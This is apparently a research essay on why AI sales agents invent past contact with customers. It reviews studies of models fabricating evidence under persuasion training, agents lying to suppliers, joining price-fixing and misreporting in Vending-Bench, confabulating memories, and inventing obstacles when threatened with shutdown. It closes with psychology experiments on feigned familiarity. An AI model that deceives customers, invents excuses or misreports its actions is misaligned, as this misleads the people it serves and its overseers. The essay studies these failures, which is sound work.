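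The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same case several times and compares the scores. It then makes the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. Truth was not part of the score, but the prosecutor's instructions included the sentence "Be honest about what you present."

After 100 training steps, both models were far more persuasive. Against the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. A juror who starts at 0.1 and moves by 0.86 ends up 96% sure of the defendant's guilt. Meanwhile, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained at least one, compared with 73% of games when the smaller model trained against the neutral juror. The models fabricated more often when the juror was harder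 to persuade, which is a concern for people like Dana, who hear from many sellers and say no to most of them.

Some of the fabrications were crude. In a case about the theft of a sailor's bag, from a collection of trials held between 1674 and 1913, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video". Neither was in evidence, and video surveillance did not exist at the time.

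Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 games played under several kinds of instructions to find out which strategies worked. Some cases are easier to win than others, and some instructions make a model more persuasive whatever tactics it uses, so the researchers removed the average effect of each case and each set-up from both the juror's final belief and the presence or absence of a given strategy before correlating the two. Misrepresenting real evidence, telling the juror what to believe, and giving false information were among the strategies with the strongest positive correlations with belief. The use of these strategies had also grown the most in training.

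However, some honest strategies, including plain logical argument, also correlated with higher reward, so training could in principle have made the prosecutor more logical instead of more dishonest. Wei and colleagues suggest that training settles on whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to discover. A small model can invent a witness in one sentence, but it may lack the skill to build a better argument from a weak file. The correlations are consistent with the lies having swayed the juror, but they do not prove it, because the prosecutor chose when to lie.

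The habit also spread to two tasks outside the courtroom. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, using facts such as whether it has a garage. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy. Neither model had trained on these conversations, but both invented substantially more in them after courtroom training, and the larger model's count more than doubled. A company that buys a model trained to persuade in one setting could therefore see the same habit in another, even if the company did no persuasion training itself.

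Several limitations weaken these results somewhat. The juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might leave things out but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true." This made the juror very easy to lie to, and fabrication would have given less of an advantage against a suspicious recipient. A judge model counted the fabrications. Doctoral students checked 30 games and agreed with 95% of its verdicts, but those games came from the untrained models and from models trained with a penalty for misconduct, not from the outcome-only runs, where fabrications were most common. Some of the increase may also reflect models losing track of what was in the file, which would be closer to a memory error than a tactic.

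The experiment shows that an outcome-only reward can produce fabrication nobody asked for, but not that the fabrication takes the form of a shared past. A prosecutor has little reason to tell a juror that they have met, and the researchers' categories would make such a claim easy to miss. Their acceptable strategies include reminding someone of past positive interactions and "Loyalty Appeals", defined as "highlighting shared history or commitment". These are reasonable when the history is real, but the judge model is instructed to check only whether a message uses them, not whether the history is true. A separate check for false information counts only specific inventions, such as a named person, a document, a date or a number. If an agent told Dana "we go back a long way", the judge could record an acceptable appeal to loyalty and no fabrication.

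### Sales pitches and political arguments

An experiment with sales pitches found a change in the same direction, but a much smaller one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write pitches for electronics based on Amazon product descriptions. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two pitches for the same product, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred, a method called rejection fine-tuning. In a variation called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. Neither method is RL in the usual sense, but in both, the models learn to imitate only the preferred pitches.

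A judge model, GPT-4o, then looked for pitches that misrepresented the product. The gains in the table are percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model.

| Model | Training | Gain in customer choices | Pitches that misrepresented the product, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | Text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
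| Llama-3.1-8B | Rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |

El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, amounting to about three extra misleading pitches per thousand. The results for the two models also cast some doubt on the idea that customers were rewarding the lies. Misrepresentation grew most in Qwen, whose sales hardly improved, while Llama sold a good deal better with only slightly more misrepresentation.

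Their social media task raises a similar doubt. The share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation more than doubled after rejection fine-tuning, from 1.66% to 3.97%. Choosing the better of two posts can at most double the share of a rare trait in the training examples, because each pair gives the trait only two chances to appear. The audience's choices therefore probably do not explain the whole increase, and fine-tuning on its own output may have made the model less careful with its source articles. Llama's disinformation became less common after training, even though users preferred its new posts.

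El and Zou did show that training made the pitches more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers. People compared pairs of pitches, one written by Llama before training with text feedback and one after, and chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The test did not separate misleading pitches from accurate ones. The pitches were also product descriptions for a general audience, which gave the model little occasion to claim that it knew the customer.

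In a far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to reduce accuracy.

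Unlike Wei and colleagues' results, this finding is about real people, but training may not have selected for lies. The models persuaded largely by filling their arguments with information. A model pushed to produce more facts will use up the ones it knows well and go on to others it has wrong. Falsehoods could then multiply even if they added nothing to the persuasion. Changing the instructions also reduced accuracy, so training was not necessary for the effect. A claimed phone call is different, because it adds no information about the issue and could persuade only by changing how the listener regards the speaker.

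### Models that were only told to persuade

If any pressure to persuade led models to lie, training for persuasion would explain little of the lying. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what leading models do when simply instructed to sell. Across two experiments, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

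When the chat listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one. When the model had instructions to steer people towards sponsored books, 61.2% did. The models told very few outright lies in doing so. The researchers defined "hard fabrication" as a favourable claim that the catalogue showed to be false, such as an invented award. Such claims were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books.

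A looser category, "embellishment", was 43 points more common. It covers plausible claims about a book's reception that nobody could confirm from the catalogue. These claims were not necessarily false, since the books came from lists of the best titles of the 2010s and 2020s, and a model's training data may well have covered how critics received them. The strongest predictors of a sponsored choice were hedging about the other books and describing them in a few flat words. Salvi and colleagues caution that these links to sales may not be causal, because the models chose the tactics themselves.

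The study is evidence against the idea that effective persuasion requires fabrication. But its results are also roughly what would be expected if training for persuasion produces fabrication, because the models weren't rewarded for selling books and had no chance to learn which lies worked. They also had whatever honesty training their developers had given them. The findings aren't directly comparable with the courtroom results, because Wei and colleagues used much smaller models and counted fabrications differently. Salvi and colleagues recorded a tactic only when all three judge models agreed it was present, which reduces false positives but probably misses some real cases.

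Their categories don't include false claims of a shared past either. Suppose a chatbot told a first-time visitor, "Last time, you said you loved thrillers." A book catalogue could not contradict that, so it would not count as a hard fabrication, and a judge might classify it as personalisation. Personalisation, which was 65 points more common for sponsored books, is defined as covering links to preferences the user had stated. Nothing in the published results suggests that the models made these preferences up, but if they had, a count of fabrications based on the catalogue would have missed it.

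### A year of haggling with suppliers

Vending-Bench gives models more time and more freedom. Other language models play the suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers in the current version are adversarial, and the headline score is an average over five simulated years. In a multiplayer version called the Arena, several agents run competing businesses.

The model's weights stay fixed throughout the test, so the results can reveal habits the model already has but cannot show where it got them. The instructions also matter. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes them as telling the model to "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". An operator who writes this has not asked the model to lie but has come close to permitting it. The results therefore offer some support both to people who blame the operator and to those who blame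 the training.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | What it told suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Invented quotes from rivals, lied about exclusivity |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Invented a cheaper rival |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Invented quotes from rivals |

Opus 4.6 told one supplier that other distributors were charging around $0.50 to $0.80 for a bag of chips and $0.70 to $1.00 for a can. Sherry reports in *An AI Ran a Simulated Vending Machine Business* that Andon Labs found the model had made these quotes up. This lie was about other companies, so it isn't a false claim of shared history.

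Opus 4.6's message about buying 500 units a month comes closer to a false claim of shared history, at least in the version on Claude World. That version refers to existing purchases, while the email that Sherry reproduces only promises future ones. But Claude World also says that the agent placed "one more order" with the supplier, which implies that the two had already done business. The agent would then have exaggerated a real relationship rather than invented one. Andon Labs' summary, as quoted by Sherry, mentions "lying to suppliers about exclusivity", which fits both versions. Without the full exchange, the safest reading is that Opus 4.6 lied about its loyalty and perhaps about its past orders.

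Deception did not increase steadily from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the company found no deceptive behaviour in Opus 4.8, after finding it in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still took part in fixing prices with competitors. It also bargained badly, agreeing to pay suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did.

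If lying explains that gap, and invented quotes can halve a supplier's price, then training a model to make money would strongly favour such quotes. But the gap may have another cause, because Opus 4.8 did poorly at nearly everything. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, often left its machine nearly empty, and refused to lower the price of a Coke when customers stopped buying. A model that careless would probably have bargained badly with or without lies.

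The lies returned within two weeks, when Andon Labs tested Fable 5. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the model told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower" when it had no such offer. Andon Labs blames training. It thinks models behave badly if their training environment rewards bad behaviour, and then produce excuses for it. This is plausible, and the changes from one model to the next suggest that something in their development made a difference. But Andon Labs tested finished models from outside. It did not compare versions from before and after a particular round of training, as Wei and colleagues did, and it presents no evidence about which behaviours Anthropic rewarded.

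The models' awareness of the test also makes it harder to predict how they would treat real people. Fable 5 reasoned at one point that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that lies to a supplier it believes is fictional might not lie to a real person like Dana, but it might also fail to recognize that Dana is real.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports more invented quotes and a record average balance of $11,182 for Opus 5. The closest any of these models clearly came to falsifying a shared past was when the later Opus 5.5 misstated to suppliers the terms they had agreed. None of the cases described here shows a model claiming earlier dealings with a supplier it had never contacted.

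Dishonesty was also not necessary to win. Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and the more honest Opus 4.8 in the Arena. In the later runs, Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and, as TechRepublic reports, still won. A reward for profit would have neither favoured nor penalised the stingier policy in those contests.

Fable 5's refusal to commit insurance fraud may be more informative about Dana's case. The model refused even when the testers tried to get it to commit the fraud, though it lied to suppliers and joined price-fixing schemes. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits may depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do, but warns against reading too much into one test. Training would produce that pattern if developers penalised only the misconduct they caught. A false claim about a call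 in March would then be risky for an agent, since a contact record can expose it. "How have you been?" would carry almost no risk, and in the worked example using it lost only one booking in a hundred.

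## The view that agents misremember

An agent may mention a call in March that never happened simply because a call would fit the text it is working from. This can happen even if no operator wants the claim and it wins no bookings. On this view, many false claims of shared history are confabulations with no persuasive aim.

### A conversation with Sarah

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claudius, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius set prices, chatted with customers on Slack, and emailed Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for a fee. The shop's full history would have been too long for the context window, so Claudius kept notes.

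On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius responded with irritation and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". During the same exchange, which ran overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family the Simpsons, in person to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

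The next morning, Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke to believe it was human. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

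The conversation with Sarah and the contract signing are both false history claims in the full sense, because Claudius was telling its supplier, Andon Labs, about their past dealings with each other. But neither claim helped Claudius persuade anyone. The first started a quarrel with Andon Labs. The second placed the signing at the Simpsons' house, and an agent trying to fool Andon Labs would probably have chosen a more believable address. For a time Claudius also told customers to pay into an account it had made up, which could only cost the shop money.

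A reward for persuasion does not explain the episode, since Anthropic describes no training for this job and mentions RL on business decisions only as a possible later improvement. Claudius had instructions to make a profit but none to claim earlier meetings. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. It notes that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius found out that it was using Slack when its instructions had described email. It also suggests giving the agent customer-relationship software, which would provide a proper record of its contacts.

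### How the gap gets filled

An agent knows its own past only from stored text. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a blog post about the AI Village, describes how easily an agent can misread that text. In the AI Village, agents built on different models share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. On the project's 238th day, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly announced that it was new there. It had apparently copied an introduction by Claude Opus 4.5. A sales agent that shares a log with other agents could similarly mistake a call with another customer for a call with Dana.

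The log also grows until it no longer fits in the context window. As *CompAct-Bench* (2026) explains, software can then either cut the earlier text or replace it with a summary, often written by a language model. Cutting can remove the only line that would have corrected the agent. Andon Labs' agents run vending machines in real offices, and the company's *Safety Report* (2025) names lost context as one reason the agents give customers false information about orders. Another is that an agent fails to use a tool that would have checked its claim.

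*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that summaries in real coding sessions dropped exclusions such as "don't touch X" far more often than descriptions of what to build. In Dana's case, a summary would probably keep "book a demonstration with Dana" but might drop "nobody has called her yet, so don't imply it". A summary can also add a false past event, for example by shortening "plan to call Dana in March" to "call with Dana in March". *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that an agent cannot detect such errors from the shortened text alone. Agents usually do not try to. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) reports that they implicitly assume their stored memories are accurate.

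Forgetting alone does not make an agent invent things, though. In a test in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), one round of compression made six in ten stored facts unrecoverable, but the model acknowledged the loss. Something other than forgetting must make an agent more likely to invent a call than to say "I have no record of that."

One such pressure is a template with a slot for an earlier contact. If the seller's software provides the line "Following up on our call on [date]" and the date is missing, the agent can leave the line out or make up a date. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, saw a model fill a comparable gap. They showed a simulated banking agent a status panel whose message broke off at "ERROR 502: Gateway Ti...". The agent completed the message, added a 30-second timeout and a retry mechanism, and told the customer about them as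 facts. An email that begins "Following up" is also incomplete, and the natural way to complete it is to mention an earlier exchange.

The other pressure on the agent is to stay consistent with what it has already written. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, a post on the blog dwyer.co.za, describes what happened when the blogger asked a coding assistant to list the worst typos in a draft article. The assistant listed five, wrote itself the reply "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft. When the blogger asked about it, the assistant answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" It had invented an earlier approval, one of the five forms of false history claim, though it wasn't trying to sell anything. A later post, *Claude mixes up*, adds a case from Reddit in which the assistant wrote a destructive command, "Tear down the H100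 too", and then attributed it to the user.

Agents that read each other's messages can build on each other's errors. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which Claude models in the AI Village tried to email charities and games journalists about 300 times. Most of the emails contained false statements, and only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. The charity Heifer International had turned down the agents' tool for checking benefits eligibility. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it, and dozens of emails later, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus 4.1's notes contained both the supposed endorsement and the rejection.

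Those emails invented a history with a third party. Sonnet 4.5 came closer to claiming a shared history when it told the games channel Wanderbots that it had followed the channel "for years". It wrote this in its first batch of emails about a new game, so errors could not have built up over many messages. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in any agent's written reasoning. But nearly all the false statements she collected from the emails made the product or the sender look better, whereas faulty memory alone should sometimes have made them look worse.

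### The same claim, in and out of role

Wei and colleagues tested whether their trained prosecutors could recognise when they had invented a claim. They call it deception if the model recognises that the evidence does not support a claim but presents it anyway, and hallucination if the model fails to recognise this.

The experiment used copies of each model saved before training, after 50 steps and after 100, and collected 100 fabricated claims from each copy. Every copy judged all three sets of claims in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw the case and the evidence and had to say whether a statement about the case was true. In the in-role version, it first saw the trial up to the message containing the fabrication. The judge then interrupted with the same question and required a truthful answer for the court record. The error rate was the share of fabricated claims that a model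 accepted as true.

The paper plots the error rates without stating the percentages, but three patterns held for both models:

- Claims invented later in training were easier to recognise. A surveillance video in a Victorian pub is an easier fabrication to spot than a slightly wrong detail.
- Copies from later in training made more errors on the same set of claims.
- Models made more errors in role than when asked directly.

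The third pattern best supports the view that agents misremember. A model could reject a claim when asked as an outsider but accept it when asked as the prosecutor about to make it. In those cases the information was available, but the role made the model worse at using it.

One plausible reason for the decline over training is that the outcome-only reward did not favour keeping track of which facts came from the file. Training also made the model more likely to present invented evidence as fact. Because the same weights produce its answer to the judge's question, that habit could carry over into calling the invented evidence true. These explanations are inferences, since the experiment measured the decline but not its cause.

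The error rate could also have risen because the model became readier to answer "true". Every statement in this test was supposed to be false, so that change would produce more errors even if the model could separate true from false as well as before. Some of the statements may also have been flawed. The paper's sample question, about the 1804 trial of a man who shot a supposed ghost, uses the statement that nobody reported seeing a phantom that night. The researchers had told the model that collected the fabrications to leave out statements about what is absent, so it should have left this one out.

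In a further experiment, Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutor models to spot fabrications while also rewarding them for persuasion. The models became nearly perfect at spotting fabrications but used almost as many improper strategies per game as before. If they had fabricated mainly because they could not tell true claims from false ones, the training should have reduced those strategies much more.

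### Agents that had the right answer

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a customer-service test, KnownLieBench, that checks what an agent knows before it speaks. The test's 112 cases cover eight areas, such as airline refunds and rental deposits, and each case has a written policy and a customer record. Before any conversation, the model answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to the original card. The results include only cases in which the customer is owed something and the model has said so.

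The model then talks to a simulated customer. In one version, its instructions give it a business reason to prefer the company's outcome but never tell it to lie. In another, the instructions tell it to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. Across 18 models, agents made false claims in about 24–25% of conversations with the incentive alone and in about 69% when told to lie. The rates behind these averages vary widely, as these results for customers with a medium level of initial trust show.

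| Model | False claims, incentive only | False claims, told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.2% | 85.9% |

Poor memory cannot easily explain these results. The policies and customer records were the same in both versions, yet changing the instructions raised Gemini's rate of false claims sevenfold. The false claims also served a purpose. Outside debt collection, 82–96% of them involved an invented policy, such as a rule about opened packages that supposedly ruled out a refund.

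However, the knowledge check covers only whether the customer is entitled to the remedy, so an agent could still be confused about a fee or deadline it mentions. The check also takes place before the conversation and outside the role. Wei and colleagues found that models recognise falsehoods less well once they are back in role, so an agent that answers correctly beforehand may not apply the same knowledge ten messages later. Inventing a policy also differs from inventing a shared past. Debt collection comes closest to the latter, because claiming a debt usually means claiming an earlier agreement. False facts appeared in 63% of the debt collection lies, but that category does not separate claims about past dealings from other false facts.

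Rodríguez and colleagues at J.P. Morgan's AI research group studied a case between an error and a lie, in which an agent invents an obstacle because its rules conflict. They became interested when a banking agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, responded to a user's threat to shut it down by reporting a made-up software error. It repeated the made-up error twice and then resumed normal service once the user backed off.

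In the controlled version, the agent had to help customers with their bills, but a workflow rule stopped it from opening the billing page. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers removed the agent's honest options one at a time, for example by forbidding it to drop its persona. At the first five pressure levels, 420 turns in all, they counted no invented obstacles, although the agent started citing "audit restrictions" that weren't in its instructions. At the sixth level, it told the customer that a hand-off between the customer records and the "billing module" was running late. Its instructions had described only a screen with a loading icon. The agent also invented obstacles in six of eight longer sessions of 60 turns each, though in one of the six it did so in only one turn.

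Rodríguez and colleagues argue that the false statements are not ordinary hallucinations. They appeared only under pressure, always excused the agent, and continued even when the agent was given the truth. When the researchers gave the agent the customer's real balance at turn 5, before it had invented anything, it used the figure. By turn 15, after three turns of inventions, it ignored the figure and continued with its story. The researchers suspect that training for consistency makes it hard for a model to take back what it has said.

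The evidence for this distinction is weaker than it looks. The agent began making things up at the sixth level, where the researchers also removed all the billing data it needed. Earlier levels had already allowed it to offer plausible explanations and hinted at excuses of this kind. The researchers ran each test of the correct balance only once, and at the highest level tested, the instructions forbade the agent to retract anything, so it was partly following instructions when it ignored the correction.

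Still, the mechanism could easily produce a claim about March. Suppose the seller's instructions say "always open with the customer's last conversation" and "never mention missing data", and Dana has had no previous conversation. The agent cannot follow both rules honestly, but inventing a call would satisfy both, even though whoever wrote the rules did not ask for a lie.

### How an error becomes a tactic

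Training can reward a false memory that happens to win compliance. In the worked example of training on bookings, the false March call appeared in 1% of emails before training, and the formula did not depend on why it appeared. The agent could have confabulated the call, and training would then make the claim more common because it led to bookings. If the results from the courtroom game apply here, the agent would also become less likely to recognise the claim as false.

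A lie can also become a false memory. The journalist Evan Ratliff, who founded a start-up staffed by AI agents, said in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that about 10% of what they told him was made up. Some phoned him to report work they had never done. R&D World reports that once one of these agents made something up, it stayed in the agent's memory permanently, and the agent later recalled it as true.

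Even a small error rate adds up under these conditions. Suppose each email to Dana has a 1% chance of introducing a false claim about a past call, and the log keeps everything the agent writes. After ten emails, the log has a nearly 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of containing such a claim. A polite answer from Dana, such as "Sorry, I don't remember our call, but do send the prices", would make the call look even better documented. If the agent mentions the call again, the claim will match its log, even if the first mention was a deliberate lie.

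It is hard to tell whether a single message is a lie or a mistake, even with the agent's written reasoning. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report*, an agent described a pricing team that did not exist. When a customer asked for the team members' names, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had no actual names and must "not fabricate real names". It then listed four names in its reasoning and gave them to the customer. It knew it was making the names up, but it seems to have treated them as placeholders.

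### Whether intent matters

Whether the agent invented the call or confused Dana with someone else matters little to her at first, because either way she gives the email more attention than she otherwise would have. Intent matters more once she objects, because an agent that has made a mistake ought to correct it. Andon Labs finds that its agents usually apologise and correct themselves. But an agent running on GPT-5, which had claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, responded to doubts by giving the tool's name and listing its inputs. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which a model responded to consultants' challenges with flattery and other persuasion techniques. An error can therefore turn into persuasion within one conversation, so an agent's reaction to a challenge is poor evidence of whether its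 claim began as a mistake.

Agents' confessions are not much more reliable. In *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, Mitchell (2026) describes how Facebook's support agent gave a user a case number for a request it had never filed. When he asked whether it had deliberately misled him to satisfy him, it replied, "Yeah, kinda." An agent that makes up a case number to please a user might agree with his accusation for the same reason.

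A software seller can be held responsible for its agent's false claims before anyone settles whether the agent misremembered. In 2024 Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the airline was still held liable for the false information the chatbot gave. A seller should not expect "the agent misremembered" to work any better as a defense, especially after the first complaint. Intent does affect how harshly to judge the seller, since writing a lie into a script is worse than failing to maintain a log. But the errors become partly intentional if the seller knows about them and keeps sending the emails.

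The remedy depends mostly on the cause. If agents misremember, operators can give them better records, remove templates that presuppose an earlier call, and let them say that they have no information. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) proposes matching each stored memory to the line of dialogue it came from, then correcting or discarding any part that the line does not support. This would catch a summary that turned a planned call into a past one. It could miss a call that never happened if the agent had mentioned it in an earlier email, because the email would appear to support the memory. To catch that error, the operator would need evidence that the agent did not write, such as the phone company's log.

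Better records would help less if an agent has learned in training to ignore them. The prosecutors in the courtroom game invented witnesses and documents even though they had the complete list of evidence in their context windows throughout.

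## Does a claimed acquaintance make people comply?

Two of the three explanations for false claims of shared history assume that the claims work. An operator has little reason to script a claim that doesn't work, and outcome-only training would make such a claim rarer. An agent that misremembers could make a false claim whether or not it works. The booking rates in the worked example, 14 per hundred with the false claim and 10 per hundred with an honest opening, were only illustrative.

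No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of an AI agent's false claim of shared history on the person who receives it. The phishing and romance-scam experiments don't test this, because the friendships and conversations they relied on were real. The existing evidence is indirect. Psychologists have studied strangers who seem slightly familiar, a software company has counted which opening lines go with successful sales calls, and memory researchers have persuaded people that invented events really happened.

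### Strangers who seem like friends

In 2004, the psychologist Jerry Burger and colleagues published three experiments on whether a small connection with a stranger makes people more willing to help. In the first, the participants were women who thought they were taking part in a study of star signs and personality. A woman secretly working for the researchers posed as another participant. She had read each participant's date of birth on a form and sometimes claimed to share her birthday. In the corridor afterwards, she asked the participant to review an eight-page essay she had written. Just over 62% agreed when she had claimed the same birthday, compared with just over 34% when she had given a different one.

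In the second experiment, a fundraiser wearing a name badge stood outside the building as participants left and asked for donations for a severely ill girl. People gave significantly more money when the badge carried their own name, but they were not as generous when the girl had their name instead, so the effect depended on sharing a name with the person asking.

In the third study, the researchers took thumbprints and told each participant that she and another participant both had "type E" prints. When they said the type was rare, found in 2% of people, a large majority agreed to review the essay. When they said it was common, found in 80%, only about half agreed, which was not significantly more than among people told nothing about fingerprints.

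The lie in the birthday experiment worked because no participant checked the other woman's birthday. However, it was a false claim of similarity, not of shared history. The fingerprint result also gives some reason to doubt that the effect would help Dana's seller. If only rare connections create a bond, claiming to have shared a table with her in Chicago should be more persuasive than claiming to have called her in March, because sellers routinely call purchasing managers.

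Earlier experiments by Burger and colleagues, from 2001, come closer to a shared past. Jeremy Dean's *The Influence of Fleeting Attraction*, an article on PsyBlog, describes how participants exchanged lists of adjectives about themselves with someone they thought was another participant. They later met that person in a corridor and heard the same request about an essay. When 17 of the 20 adjectives had matched, 77% agreed, compared with 60% for ten matches and 43% for three. Half of the 34-point gap between the highest and lowest figures therefore came from people's reluctance to help someone unlike themselves, which an agent cannot exploit by inventing a friendship.

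In another version, participants sat in silence with the stranger for a couple of minutes before the request. According to Dean, this also doubled compliance. It is the only experiment in the series where the two people had nothing but earlier contact to connect them. But that contact was real, and the participant could recognise the stranger's face. Dana has never dealt with the agent that emails her, so she has nothing to recognise.

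*Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004), a review of research on compliance, explains these results by a rule of thumb. People generally do more for those they like, and because this rule usually serves them well, they apply it to strangers without noticing. This is more likely when they have a lot on their minds, for example when someone asks them face to face and without warning. *When opportunity knocks* (Burger and Caldwell, 2011) describes the rule as agreeing to requests from friends, and adds that people also apply it to someone who only acts like a friend. It cites an experiment by Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues in which people complied more often after a short, trivial conversation with the requester than after hearing the requester talk at them. Presumably, this is because people associate conversation with friends and speeches with strangers.

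On this account, "How have you been?" could make Dana comply even if she doesn't believe that she knows the caller. Friends ask this question, and she has to say something back. The account also predicts a weaker effect in email, which she can read at her own pace, than in a call from a voice agent that interrupts her at work.

One of Burger and Caldwell's own experiments gives some reason to doubt that a brief conversation makes people more likely to comply. Callers telephoned 153 students at random and invited them to take part in a 15-minute study. Before the invitation, they asked one group their age and sex and told them their answers were perfect. They asked a second group nothing. Students scored 2 if they agreed and turned up, 1 if they only agreed, and 0 if they did neither. The first group averaged 0.61 and the second 0.57, so the short exchange made almost no difference. A third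 group, told that their answers made them unusually suitable, averaged 0.90. With about fifty students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of conversation. However, it used unexpected phone calls, which are more like a sales call than a meeting in a corridor is.

The experiments also differ from Dana's case in who took part and what was at stake. Cialdini and Goldstein warn that nearly all of Burger's participants were female and that the effects may be weaker in men. The participants were mostly students, and the favours took them an hour at most. Dolinski and colleagues suggest that people think harder about topics that matter to them, so friendly conversation could even backfire on those topics. This may apply to a purchasing manager, whose job includes thinking hard about offers from strangers.

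Published effects like this also tend to shrink when other researchers repeat the work. When researchers recently retested 274 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, 151 held up, and the median effect fell by 58% in studies where sizes could be compared. If the birthday effect shrank by the same proportion, the gap would fall from 28 percentage points to about 12. This is only a rough estimate, because a median is a poor guide to any one experiment, but a 12-point gain would still be valuable to a seller.

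### Real ties outside the laboratory

Fundraisers and salespeople have tested some of these ideas on larger groups, mostly with real connections. *Name Similarity Encourages Generosity* describes a field experiment with 30,297 potential donors to DonorsChoose, a charity platform for teachers. People who received an email about a teacher with their own surname were more likely to open it, click on the link and donate, and they gave more money overall. This is some of the most relevant evidence for an agent that writes emails, because a coincidence in the text changed what people did before any conversation. However, the shared surnames were real and recipients could see the match in the email, whereas they couldn't see whether a claimed call in March had happened.

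Jiang, Hoegg and colleagues (2010), in *The Persuasive Role of Incidental Similarity on Attitudes and Purchase Intentions*, found a similar pattern in sales, where customers who shared a birthday or birthplace with a salesperson had a more favourable attitude and a stronger intention to buy. The researchers attribute this to a need for connection. In a summary for estate agents, they recommend asking new clients casual questions to discover such coincidences. A dishonest agent can claim to share a birthday with every client, though this would be true of only about one in 365.

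Remembering someone's name signals acquaintance more directly. Howard, Gengler and Jain had a professor meet students in class and then see them individually the next day. He greeted some by name and told others he could not recall theirs, and later offered them all cookies for sale. Of the students he greeted by name, 77% bought some, compared with 38% of the others. The difference persisted (64% against 25%) when the cookies were in another room and students had no reason to think the professor would know whether they had paid. The students probably felt flattered and wanted to return the compliment. Dana would probably feel less flattered by an email that uses her name, because she knows software fills it in.

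Evidence from charities is mixed. In a field experiment, the American Red Cross found that reminding people of their identity as previous donors made them more likely to give. But when public television stations and a national non-profit randomly chose which of more than half a million new donors would get a thank-you call, the calls had no effect on whether people gave again. Professional fundraisers had predicted that the calls would raise donor retention by about 80%. Their error matters here because the belief that a claimed acquaintance works comes mainly from people who persuade for a living.

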